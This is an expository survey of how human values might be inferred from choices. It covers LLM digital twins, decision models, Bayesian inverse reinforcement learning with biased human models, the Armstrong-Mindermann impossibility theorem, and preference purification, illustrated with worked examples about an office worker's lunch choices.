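Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built digital twins of 1,784 people from their answers to more than 500 questions. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the twins scored 0.748. Models given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, models given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The correlation between a person's answers and the twin's averaged only 0.20, though demographics alone gave 0.145. Peng and colleagues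 list excessive rationality among the twins' five main distortions. InternetUA's *Цифрові двійники ШІ* (2026), a news report on the study, adds that the twins ran on GPT-4.1 and copied irrational behaviour only when reproducing well-known research from their training data.

Agreement of 0.748 is less impressive when compared with how well a guess based on the average person does. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for personality questionnaires, where most models stayed close to what is typical of the population. In the Psych-201 tests, giving a model facts about a participant, such as age, education and questionnaire results, barely changed how well it predicted that participant's choices.

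Simulating a population is more promising. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared eight language models with ten decision models. Decision models are a newer kind of system that returns a probability for each option on a list instead of writing text. One test used a survey asking US households how they would adjust their spending if their future earnings changed by 10%. The four leading decision models matched the spread of answers better than every language model. All but two of the language models did worse than an even split across the options, because they gave the same few answers too often.

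Another test used a field experiment in which job applicants chose between a standard office job and a more flexible one at various wages. As the pay gap changed, the share of applicants choosing each job shifted gradually. The leading decision models reproduced this gradual shift, while the language models switched abruptly from one job to the other, like people in the Boltzmann model with a very large β. A value learner tested on such simulated people would see almost no random error in their choices and could look much better than it is.

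A model can perform a task well and still predict people's choices poorly. *S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026) tested decision models on 24 cognitive tasks, including one in which players sort cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning. With each model's standard way of choosing, the open model that sorted most accurately, out of seven, predicted people's choices worse than random guessing. Minitaur, a small relative of Centaur trained on Psych-101, predicted them best, scoring 1.34 against 1.39 for guessing (lower is better), but a baseline made for the task scored 0.84. In the slot-machine game, a simple learning model fitted to 25 people scored 0.400 and Minitaur 0.409. A specialised model can therefore still be the better choice when the task is known, at least compared with a general model of Minitaur's size.

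### Why these models cannot simply be inverted

Inferring a person's reward function with Bayes' rule requires the probability of their behaviour given each possible reward function. Centaur and CORE instead give the probability of the next choice given a transcript. After seeing the office worker buy lunch on eight of ten days, such a model may accurately predict her next lunch choice, but like BEAST-GB it has no parameter for how much she values lunch or savings.

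Looking inside the model for such a quantity may not help, because a model can predict accurately without one. The impossibility theorem discussed later also limits what more choice data could reveal. Another difficulty is that the training data include few cases of people pursuing different goals in the same situation, since most of these experiments asked participants to earn points or give correct answers.

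One way around this is to state the goal in the prompt. An observer could describe the office worker's circumstances, add that she would rather save money than buy lunch, and record the probability the model gives to each action. Repeating this for every candidate goal provides the likelihoods for Bayes' rule. Suppose a model gives a 90% chance of buying lunch to someone who prefers the lunch and a 60% chance to someone who prefers saving. If the observer starts with a probability of 0.2 that she prefers the lunch, one purchase raises it to 0.27. If the model instead predicts nearly rational behavior and gives the saver only a 10% chance of buying, the same purchase raises it to 0.69.

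The accuracy of the answers depends on how well the model predicts the effect of goals on behaviour, which the tests above hardly examine. A suitable experiment would assign people different goals in the same task and check whether changing the stated goal changes the model's predictions in the same way as it changes people's behaviour. The weak effect of personal facts in the Psych-201 tests is a reason for caution, although age and education are much less informative about a choice than a goal is.

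Two other uses of a general model do not require a separate variable for what people want. One is to measure how much predictable behaviour a smaller human model leaves unexplained. If the Boltzmann model scores 0.60 on a set of choices and Centaur scores 0.45, where lower is better, the Boltzmann model is treating a predictable pattern as noise. That pattern may be a bias worth modelling or just a habit of pressing the left button, so researchers still have to examine the choices where the two models disagree most.

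General models can also simulate people for testing value learners in tasks where the experimenter sets the rewards. Many of the tests described earlier used simulated people who followed exactly the human model the learner assumed. Using CORE or Centaur instead would make the test harder, because neither follows the learner's assumptions. A learner that failed to recover the known rewards from the simulated choices would probably struggle with real people too. Success would be weaker evidence of how the learner would perform with real people, especially in tasks that depend on planning, where CORE's simulated participants can differ from real ones.

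## How a choice model becomes an inference about values

A human model predicts behaviour from wants. To go the other way, an observer has to combine the model with a prior and with what the person actually did, while allowing for everything else about her that is unknown. The full procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a family of human models, such as a present-biased planner and a consistent one, and decide which of their parameters to fix and which to infer.
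2. Give every model, parameter value and reward function a prior probability, using experimental data where they exist.
3. For every combination, calculate how likely the person's choices would be.
4. Multiply each likelihood by its prior probability, then divide by the total so that the results add up to one.
5. For each reward function, add up the results over all the models and parameter values.
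6. Predict choices that played no part in the calculation, and go back to the first step if the predictions are poor.

In symbols, steps 2 to 5 are

P(R | D) ∝ P(R) × Σ P(M) × Σ P(φ | M) × P(D | R, φ, M)

where D is the observed choices, M is a human model and φ is its parameters, such as β or the present-bias parameter b. The first sum runs over models and the second over parameter values. The formula assumes that what a person wants tells us nothing in advance about how she chooses.

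The first step limits all the others, because the observer cannot discover a kind of mistake that no model in the family allows. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) compares 13 classes of earlier methods for imitating people or inferring their rewards. Only five allow a person to be wrong about how the world works. Adding a bias does not always require a new algorithm. Evans and colleagues wrote their naive and sophisticated planners as short programs in a language that carries out steps 3 to 5 automatically, so a researcher can change the planner without changing the rest.

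### Cake today, fruit next week

Suppose the office worker takes cake when someone brings it round, but orders fruit for a meeting a week away. She values either health or pleasure more, and the observer gives each a probability of 1/2. The observer considers two models of how she chooses. A present-biased person usually takes cake on the spot, whatever she values, but follows her values when ordering ahead. A consistent person follows her values in both situations, with a 10% error rate. Suppose also that experiments suggest 60% of people are present-biased. All these numbers are invented.

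| | Cake now | Fruit next week | Both choices | Prior | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased, values health | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Biased, values pleasure | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Consistent, values health | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Consistent, values pleasure | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

Each value in the last column is the product of the two columns before it, divided by the sum of those products, 0.2805. Adding the two rows for health gives a probability of 0.83 that she values health. The probability that she is present-biased also rises, from 0.60 to 0.87. An observer who considered only consistent people would keep the probability that she values health at 0.50, because one of her two choices must then be an error and the observer could not tell which.

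The figure of 0.83 is an average over the two models. The probability that she values health is 0.88 under the present-biased model and 0.50 under the consistent model. The observer weights these by 0.87 and 0.13, the models' probabilities given her choices. An observer who used only the more probable model would be a little too confident. The weights depend on how well each model predicted her choices. Averaged over the two possible values, the present-biased model gave her choices a probability of 0.41 and the consistent model gave them 0.09. A very flexible model gets no advantage from this rule, because it must spread its probability over everything it could have explained.

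The table shows how much the starting figure of 0.6 matters. It gives the probability that she values health for other starting figures, first after her two choices and then after she makes the same two choices again.

| Prior probability of present bias | After one pair of choices | After two pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
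| 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.98 |

An observer who is unsure whether a bias applies should give it a small prior probability instead of leaving it out, because no amount of evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero. The difference between a prior of 0 and one of 0.1 therefore matters a great deal, and it grows as the person repeats the same choice, while the difference between 0.6 and 0.9 hardly matters.

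Evans and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in their doughnut example. When they lowered the prior probability of large random errors, the probability that the walker preferred the café rose above 0.59, because the detour was then harder to explain as a random error.

The last step is to check predictions. Before the second pair of choices, the averaged model gives a 58% chance that she will again take cake and order fruit, while the consistent model gives 9%. If she does this most weeks, the consistent model is clearly wrong. But she might be ordering fruit because her colleagues can see the order form, in which case the predictions would be just as good but the conclusion about health would be wrong.

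### Learning about one person from many

The observer can estimate the share of present-biased people from other people's choices, without a laboratory study. With the numbers above, 28% of people should make this pair of choices if 60% are present-biased. If only about 12% of her colleagues do, the share of present-biased people is probably closer to 10%, and the probability that she values health falls to 0.63, even though her own choices have not changed.

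A hierarchical model builds this reasoning in. It assumes that each person's parameters come from a population distribution, and it estimates the distribution and the individuals together. If the distribution is a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a person's own choices give an estimate with standard error s, the combined estimate is

w × own estimate + (1 − w) × population average, where w = σ² / (σ² + s²)

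Suppose loss aversion averages 1.5 in the population, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The estimate of the office worker's coefficient from ten choices is 3, with a standard error of 1. Then w is 0.2 and the combined estimate is 1.8. If the estimate from a hundred choices were still 3, its standard error would be about 0.32 and the combined estimate would be 2.6. Statisticians call this pull towards the average shrinkage.

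The alternatives to a hierarchical model are to fit each person separately or to fit one set of parameters to everybody. *Revealing Neurocomputational Mechanisms of Reinforcement Learning and Decision-Making With the hBayesDM Package*, which describes software for hierarchical models, points out that separate fits are noisy when data are scarce and that a single group fit ignores individual differences.

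In *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters*, Mkrtchian, Valton and Roiser (2023) tested 50 people twice, two weeks apart, and fitted hierarchical models to their choices. In a task with four slot machines, the learning rate for punishments had a reliability of 0.63 when they fitted the two sessions separately, and 0.85 when they estimated the correlation between sessions within one model. Risk aversion and loss aversion in a gambling task were also reliable. Because shrinkage makes people's estimates more alike, one person's parameters might predict another person's choices almost as well as that person's own parameters do. The team found, however, that each person's parameters from the first session predicted their later choices better than other people's parameters did. The parameter for completely random responses showed no reliability.

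The same idea can carry information forward. *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* describes using the distributions from a first session as the prior for a second. An assistant could likewise use what it inferred one month as its prior for the next.

Shrinkage improves estimates on average by making unusual people look more ordinary. If the office worker's true loss aversion is 3, the estimate of 1.8 after ten choices is less accurate than the one based only on her own choices. An observer who also uses a population prior for rewards will at first underestimate unusual wants, which are the ones a general-purpose default helps least with.

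### Models without a likelihood formula

Step 3 requires the probability of the observed choices. BEAST and many other models have no known formula for this probability, but they can be used to simulate choices. Simulation-based inference uses these simulations in place of a formula.

The simplest version needs no mathematics. If we simulate 10,000 office workers with the probabilities in the cake example, about 2,805 of them will take cake and order fruit. Of these, 2,340 value health, which is 83%, the same answer as before. With longer records, exact matches become rare. Twenty choices between two options can turn out in more than a million ways, so hardly any simulated person will match a real one exactly. Accepting near matches reduces the number of simulations needed but makes the answer less accurate.

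Researchers now usually train neural networks instead. *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models* (2024) describes the usual arrangement. A computer draws parameters from the prior, simulates a data set for each draw, and uses the pairs to train two networks. One network compresses a data set into a short summary, and the other turns the summary into probabilities for the parameters. After training, the networks can process a new person's choices almost instantly. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) notes that researchers use the method even when they do have a formula, because they can train the networks once and then analyse any number of data sets.

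Each network normally works for only one human model. Huang, Schumacher and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling*, trained a network called CogFormerV2 that covers 14.6 billion versions of three families of decision models, including drift-diffusion. The versions differ in which parameters vary and what affects them. Training took about a day on one graphics processor. On simulated data from the drift-diffusion family, the network's typical error was 0.054, compared with 0.046 for networks trained on a single version. Having one network for many versions makes it much easier to compare rival models, as step 5 requires.

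A network can fit a model quickly even if the model is wrong. When Huang and colleagues applied the network to 72 people judging whether statements were true, the fitted drift-diffusion model's predicted response times were off by 110 milliseconds on average, and usually too short. Networks also cannot recover information that is missing from the data. In a test with the attention model of Krajbich, Armel and Rangel, neither CogFormerV2's summaries nor a network built for that model could reliably recover θ, the weight of the option a person is not looking at. Networks of this kind are also trained only on simulated people, so their estimates for someone who behaves unlike any of the simulations may be badly wrong.

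### Pre-training a network on a cognitive model

Bourgin and colleagues used simulated choices differently. They trained their network to imitate BEAST, then fine-tuned it on human choices in very small steps so that it would adjust what it had learned from BEAST without losing it. CPC15 has only 90 problems, which is far too few to learn from scratch how people choose between gambles but enough to correct a theory that is already roughly right. The fine-tuned network had an error of 0.0053, 24% below the best earlier result. BEAST alone had an error of 0.0099, and an ordinary neural network trained only on the human choices had an error of 0.0739.

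The network predicts choices better, but it can't be used to infer values because it has no input for what people want, which leaves step 3 with nothing to vary. A network trained to imitate BEAST under many different reward functions would have such an input. However, human data record what people chose but usually not what they wanted, so fine-tuning on them could improve the network's predictions by changing what the reward input means. Fine-tuning on experiments that assign people different goals would reduce this risk.

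### People who choose in order to teach

So far the office worker has chosen as if nobody were watching, but she may choose differently if she knows that an assistant is learning from her. Ho and Griffiths point out that someone teaching the even numbers could give the examples 2, 2 and 2, but that 2, 4 and 6 would be much more helpful. They also describe an experiment in which people moved around a grid, either just doing the task or also showing an onlooker which tiles were safe. An ordinary inverse reinforcement learning algorithm inferred the rewards better from the people who were also teaching the onlooker.

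Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, designed a robot that expects to be taught. Their starting point is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game in which a person and a robot share a reward function that only the person knows. The person follows the Boltzmann model, but the value of her action now includes its effect on what the robot believes:

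P(a | R) ∝ exp(βQ(a, c; R))

new c(R) ∝ P(a | R) × c(R)

Here c(R) is the probability the robot assigns to reward function R, and Q is the reward the pair can expect if she takes action a. The two equations depend on each other because how informative her action is depends on how the robot interprets it, and the right interpretation depends on why she chose it. Fisac and colleagues solve both equations together, working backwards from the last step of the task.

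In their example, a person wants soup, but the robot believes that she wants salad. She waits one turn. A robot that takes her actions at face value learns too little from this. If the robot instead expects her to teach it, it infers that she must want soup, because she would have added spinach if she wanted salad. With four possible recipes and a fairly consistent simulated cook (β = 5), the pair made the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% under ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. With a very erratic cook (β = 1), the figures were 29% and 24%. The simulated cooks followed the model exactly, so these results don't show whether real cooks would teach this way.

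A robot that assumes a person is teaching may draw the wrong conclusion if she is not. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a person going about her business is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a teacher always takes the grass. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees her take the pavement. If it assumes that she is going about her business, the probability that grass is allowed falls to 1/3. If it assumes that she is teaching, the probability falls to zero, and the robot becomes certain that grass is forbidden when it may not be.

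Milli and Dragan prove that expecting teaching from a non-teacher hurts performance at least as much as taking a teacher literally. With a literal robot, a teacher does at least as well as a non-teacher because she adapts to that robot. A non-teacher does at least as well with a literal robot as with one that expects teaching, because the literal robot's interpretation is the best response to her. The proof holds for any task in which the person and the robot share a goal, provided that people who try to teach do not make things worse.

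They then tested both robots on demonstrations from 60 people who moved around grids with three colours of tile, each either safe or costly. The literal robot inferred the rewards more accurately from people who were not teaching. It also did slightly better with people who were teaching, though that difference could be due to chance. Part of the reason is that only 70% of those asked to teach fitted the teaching model better than the literal one. In simulations, that mixture lowered the accuracy of the robot using the teaching model to 90% and barely affected the literal robot. The mixture does not explain the whole result, so real teachers must also differ from the model in other ways.

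Letting the robot assume a mixture of teaching and ordinary behaviour predicted people's actions far better but did not improve its inferences. Milli and Dragan show with a small example that a model can predict better and infer worse. Put in terms of food, it has nine people whose wants are already known:

| | Cake | Sandwich | Fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people who value pleasure | 2 | 1 | 0 |
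| Six people who value health | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Suppose one model matches these frequencies, while a second, inaccurate model has people who value health taking a sandwich two-thirds of the time and fruit one-third. The nine choices are four times as probable under the accurate model. But suppose an observer starts with even odds that each person values health, then sees someone choose a sandwich. The probability that this person values health stays at 1/2 under the accurate model and rises to 2/3 under the inaccurate one. Because two of the three sandwich eaters do value health, the inaccurate model gives a higher joint probability to what the nine people actually want (0.148, compared with 0.125 under the accurate model).

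This happens because the observer's prior is wrong. It gives even odds to a person valuing health or pleasure, when twice as many of these people value health, and the less accurate model's error happens to offset that mistake. With the right prior, the accurate model leads to better inferences. An observer who improves the human model but keeps a poorly chosen prior over what people want may therefore end up further from the truth.

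### Computing cost

Every candidate reward function implies a different best plan, so the computer has to solve the planning problem again for each one. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how quickly the computation grows. One pass of a standard planning method can take as many operations as the number of actions times the square of the number of states. Six variables with ten possible values each produce a million states, so with four actions a single pass can take four trillion operations, and the method needs many passes. Unknown features of the person multiply the work further, since trying ten values for each of five unknowns means 100,000 combinations.

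Large applications therefore simplify the human model. The largest that Rawat and Rust know of, built by Matt Barnes and colleagues, used 360 million parameters to infer the route preferences of Google Maps users from 110 million trips. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. Assuming that people plan ten steps ahead is more realistic than assuming they plan the whole journey and takes less computation, and the team found that it predicted routes at least as well.

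Hidden mental states usually increase the computation that inference requires. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, infer which objects a driver tends to overlook. The likelihood is a sum over every set of objects the driver might have noticed, and ten objects make 1,024 sets. To avoid planning separately for each set, they trained one driving network in advance and hid objects from it. In a small simulated world, they recovered a tendency to ignore traffic cones more accurately than a tendency to ignore parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that simulated drivers paid attention to parked cars even when biased toward ignoring them, so the bias had little effect on their driving. The method assumed the drivers' rewards were known, and inferring those too would be harder and slower.

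Planning is even harder when the person is teaching the robot, because the computer must also track what the robot might come to believe. Fisac and colleagues note that problems of this type have no efficient general solution, and their kitchen example had only three ingredients.

### From the laboratory to daily life

The priors in step 2 come mostly from laboratory tasks, but Pike and colleagues found that similar parameters are mostly unrelated across tasks. They also compared the parameters with mental health questionnaires to see whether they relate to life outside the tasks. Parameters from only two of the five tasks were related to symptoms, and only weakly.

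Laboratory results are therefore more useful for setting a wide population prior than for describing one person. The observer can then narrow the prior with the person's choices in the setting that matters. The stability that Mkrtchian and colleagues found within a task gives some reason to expect that last month's lunch choices will help the observer interpret next month's.

Tasks that resemble everyday activities may narrow the gap. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated motorway. Their method infers one reward function for the whole group and lets planning depth vary with the situation. It predicted 64.7% of held-out actions at the crossing and 71.8% on the motorway, versus 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard method that assumes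 unlimited foresight. The two methods inferred consistent rewards, so the better human model improved predictions without greatly changing the conclusion about what people wanted. Participants in both tasks still had a score to aim for, unlike people in daily life.

People also change over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that even methods that infer a person's mistakes have assumed that her policy stays fixed. If an observer treats the weeks when someone is still trying out cafés as settled behaviour, the observer will take her one visit to a café she disliked as evidence that she likes it.

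## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes

Different combinations of values and mistakes can predict the same behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that if the observer assumes nothing about how people choose, every possible reward function fits their behaviour.

### The impossibility theorem

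The argument assumes the best case for the observer, who knows the person's whole policy π and how each action changes the world, so further watching would add nothing. The observer must find a planner p (a human model) and a reward function R that together reproduce the policy, π = p(R). The planner may be any function that turns reward functions into policies.

Now pick any reward function at all. A planner that ignores the reward and always returns π fits her policy, so that reward function remains possible. Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial, and a person who ignores her own wants is an odd hypothesis. But less odd planners cause the same trouble. Suppose the office worker can buy lunch at the café or eat food from home, and always buys:

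| Human model | Reward for the café | Reward for food from home | Best help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the better option | 1 | 0 | Reserve a table |
| Tempted: adds 2 to the café's value at noon | 0 | 1 | Pack a lunch |
| Anti-rational: takes the worse option | 0 | 1 | Pack a lunch |
| Habit: goes to the café whatever she wants | Any | Any | Unknown |

Observing her in another situation doesn't help. If she eats at her desk when it rains, the rational version prefers food from home on wet days, the anti-rational version prefers the café on wet days, and the habit becomes "café when dry, desk when wet". Each pair of values and decision procedure gives her behaviour a probability of 1, so under Bayes' rule their relative odds stay the same as in the prior.

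Inverse reinforcement learning has milder ambiguities that more observation can cure. As Rawat and Rust explain, an observer who knows the human model can still confuse R with any reward function of the form

R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a)h(s′) − h(s)

where h is any function of the state. This adds a bonus for arriving somewhere and takes it away on leaving, so behaviour stays the same. Watching the person in two settings where actions have sufficiently different effects removes the ambiguity, except for a constant. That cure depends on knowing the human model. If the assumed model is wrong, it can fit her policy perfectly and still give the wrong rewards.

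An observer who assumes more about how a person chooses can infer more about her values. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers someone whose choices improve with practice until, on average, they are nearly as good as the best available. Her behaviour reveals her favourite action in each situation, but generally not how she ranks the others. An observer who also assumes Boltzmann choice can estimate the whole reward function. The paper notes that this assumption requires her to judge the value of every action perfectly.

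An assistant that doesn't know which reward function is right cannot eliminate the risk of a bad outcome by being cautious. Suppose it can reserve a table or pack a lunch, and the right choice is worth 1 to the office worker and the wrong one −1. Always reserving could turn out 2 worse than the right choice, and so could always packing. Tossing a coin lowers the expected shortfall to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a general result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that no policy can guarantee an expected shortfall of less than half the worst possible one.

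### Why the simplest pair may be the wrong one

Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both. Suppose, for illustration, that the shortest program for the office worker's policy is 1,000 bits long. Any program that produces a fitting pair becomes a program for the policy if we add instructions to apply the planner to the reward, which might take 10 bits. The program for a fitting pair must therefore be at least 990 bits long.

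Now suppose the person is rational and wanted to do exactly what she did. Her reward is 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, and her planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Describing this planner and reward takes perhaps 30 bits more than the 1,000 needed for the policy, or 1,030 in all. That is almost as short as the description of any such pair could be, but under this pair every lapse counts as something she wanted.

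A reasonable pair probably needs more, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and where it applies. Armstrong and Mindermann mention anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay, and the effect is apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also point out that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that one person may change her mind about which choice was rational. So the reasonable pair contains judgements that are not in the policy.

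This part of the argument is a conjecture, and it matters more than the paper's emphasis on near-ties suggests. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so a hypothesis that is 40 bits shorter is about a trillion times more probable. If the reasonable pair were only 990 bits long, the prior would strongly favour it over the 1,030-bit pair. The anti-rational pair is harder to dismiss, because a program that picks the smallest number is as short as one that picks the largest. Simplicity therefore gives no clear reason to favour the hypothesis that a person pursues her goals over the hypothesis that she pursues their opposite.

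The lengths also depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair takes one symbol, but they would first need to know which pair is true.

People infer what others want and often reach the same conclusions, so they must share assumptions that did not come from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. One example is that people usually do not choose what they think is worst.

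Evidence about how a person reaches a decision could also help. In one of their examples, Alice holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and think her cards are better. Or she may want Bob to win, to flatter him, and infer from his confidence that his cards are better. If we could read her decision procedure, we might see whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose. But first we would have to know which signal in her brain stands for "I expect to win".

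### Learning people's biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, asked how few assumptions a value learner needs. They simulated 12 kinds of walker on random grids. Each grid had 196 squares, and seven of the squares carried a reward or a penalty. One walker was perfectly rational. Five each had one bias: naive present bias, sophisticated present bias, short-sightedness, or too much or too little confidence that a move would go as planned. The other six were copies of these six that also made random errors.

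The human model was a neural network that took a grid and its rewards and returned a policy. Training could either adjust the network to fit known rewards, or keep the network fixed and adjust the rewards until its policy matched the walker's. Shah and colleagues assumed throughout that a walker plans the same way on similar grids. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption about people, who may use different shortcuts for different tasks.

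That assumption alone doesn't rule out the anti-rational walker, so they tried two additions. In one version, the learner knew the rewards in 7,000 of the 8,000 grids and learned the planner from those. In the other, it knew no rewards but assumed the walker was close to rational. Its network first learned to imitate a rational walker, and training then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

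The table shows how much reward an ideal planner would earn by pursuing the rewards each method inferred, as a percentage of the maximum. The last column gives results for predictions on new grids with the same rewards but different walls.

| Method | Reward earned, average of 12 walkers | Reward earned, rational walker | Actions predicted, rational walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
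| Learned planner, starting from rationality | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learned planner, no such start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann choice | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Network that assumes rationality | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Exact planning calculation | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

The third row illustrates the impossibility theorem. Without a rational starting point, the learner predicted actions best but recovered almost nothing about the rewards. For the rational walker, exact planning recovered the rewards well but had a low predictive score, partly because several moves are often equally good.

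Learning the biases worked better than assuming a fixed human model when both methods used a neural network. But the network only approximates planning, and Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from this approximation far outweighs the benefit of learning the biases. Their figures support that conclusion for walkers who made no random errors. For these walkers, exact planning earned 87.5% to 98.9% of the maximum reward, even when the walker was biased, while the planner learned from known rewards earned 81.0% to 91.8%. For walkers who made random errors, exact planning sometimes earned less than 10%, while the learned planner never earned less than 79%.

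These walkers were far simpler than people, and most of them still reached a good square. An observer who assumes rationality can do well in that case, because where a walker stops shows what she wanted. The same assumption could mislead an observer of the office worker, who usually ends up at the café but may prefer not to be there.

### What laboratory experiments can add

Experimenters can assign participants a goal and treat it as the known reward when fitting a model of their decisions. To apply that model elsewhere, an observer has to assume that participants really had the assigned goal and that the same process produces their choices outside the laboratory.

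Suppose a careful answer earns a participant 5 cents more than a quick one but takes 20 seconds longer. An observer who assumes she only wants money will count her quick answers as errors and fit a low rationality parameter. But if she values her time at more than $9 an hour, the quick answers are the right choice. If the observer then used the low parameter to interpret what she chooses for lunch, they would mistake real preferences for noise.

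An experimenter can test whether a participant is answering quickly to leave early by keeping everyone until the same time. If the quick answers disappear, the participant was trying to leave early. In a more general test, the experimenter assigns people two goals in turn, such as scoring as many points as possible and then as few as possible. The experimenter fits a model of how people choose to the first set of choices, then uses it to infer the goal behind the second. If the inferred goal is wrong, either the participants did not adopt the assigned goals or the way they choose changes with the goal.

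The assumption that the same process operates elsewhere is doubtful, since Eckstein and colleagues and Pike and colleagues found that many parameters did not carry over even between laboratory tasks. Testing the assumption in daily life requires a setting where there is little doubt about people's goals. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) mentions energy markets, where suppliers sell an identical product at different tariffs. Customers presumably want to pay less, but they often miss the cheapest tariff when the tariffs are complicated. A researcher could fit a human model to people's choices between complicated prices in the laboratory, then check whether it predicts how much the same people overpay for energy at home.

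Passing these tests would make a human model much more credible, but it would not get around the theorem. A participant who hates money and reliably picks what she thinks is the worst option would produce the same data as one who likes money and chooses well. Experimenters ignore this possibility because they assume people who sign up for paid work want the pay. This is a sensible normative assumption, and the experiment depends on it.

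The assigned goal also determines what counts as an error. Refusing a favourable bet is a mistake by definition if participants are supposed to want the highest average payment, but it may not be one if they are also allowed to dislike losing.

### Biases as mistakes

Two accounts can explain why the office worker refuses an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100. The first puts loss aversion in her reward function, so she minds losses and chooses accordingly. The second puts it in the human model, so she cares only about the money but exaggerates the loss when she decides. Both accounts can give the same probability for every choice she will ever make, so comparing their predictions cannot show which is right. But an assistant acting for her should refuse the bet if the first account is right and accept it if the second is.

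Many behavioural economists favour the second kind of account. They try to work out what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues, following the philosopher Daniel Hausman, call this preference purification. It is appealing because it lets a helper correct errors while deferring to the person's own judgement of what is good for her. This matters most when the helper can't ask her, as when a doctor has only an unconscious patient's inconsistent answers to an old survey.

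One such correction, published in 2001 by Wakker and two colleagues, removes loss aversion and replaces the decision weights with the real probabilities. Under the 1992 estimates, the refused bet is worth −32 before the correction and about +2.5 after it, so the assistant would accept the bet.

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) try to judge what is better for a person without assuming underlying preferences. They define a choice situation as the options plus the circumstances of the choice, such as its timing or how the options are described. A person unambiguously chooses x over y if she never picks y when x is available, whatever the circumstances. If she takes cake on the spot but orders fruit for next week, neither is unambiguously better for her. Some would trust the advance order because it is free of temptation, and others the choice on the spot because she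 appreciates the pleasure only in the moment. Bernheim and Rangel argue that choices alone cannot settle which to trust, and they accept the ambiguity.

This framework does allow an observer to set aside choices that a person made without properly understanding her options. American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, but nobody concludes that they wanted to be hit by a car. Such a suspect choice counts as a mistake if it conflicts with choices the person made when she understood her options. If the office worker avoids her soup because she wrongly thinks it is unsafe, that choice is suspect. Her choice to take the cake is suspect only if there is evidence that she misunderstood something about it.

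In 2016 Bernheim gave a different foundation for this distinction. Someone who picks a yellow box because she misremembers which fruit is inside is wrong about the box's contents, not about which fruit she likes. Bernheim argues that behavioural economics has found many errors about which actions lead to which outcomes, but none about what people care about for its own sake. He also points out that common definitions of a mistake are circular, because economists identify mistakes as choices that conflict with true preferences and then infer true preferences from the choices that are not mistakes.

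Under this approach, an assistant could correct a false belief without deciding whether impatience is a flaw, but it would often be unable to determine exactly what a person values. For example, if someone won't pay more than $3 for an object but won't sell it for less than $5, the assistant could conclude only that they value it at something between the two.

### The objection to an inner rational agent

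Infante and colleagues argue that purification assumes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. On this view, psychology explains a person's errors, but nothing explains how the agent inside reaches consistent preferences. They illustrate the problem with a 1990 experiment in which students who had been given a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The gap looks irrational, but it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

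They also imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is nearer the front, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also perfect self-control and unlimited information and intelligence. SuperReasoner knows what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts don't determine which is better overall, he may still feel drawn to whichever is nearer the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. So a choice that depends on the display need not be a mistake.

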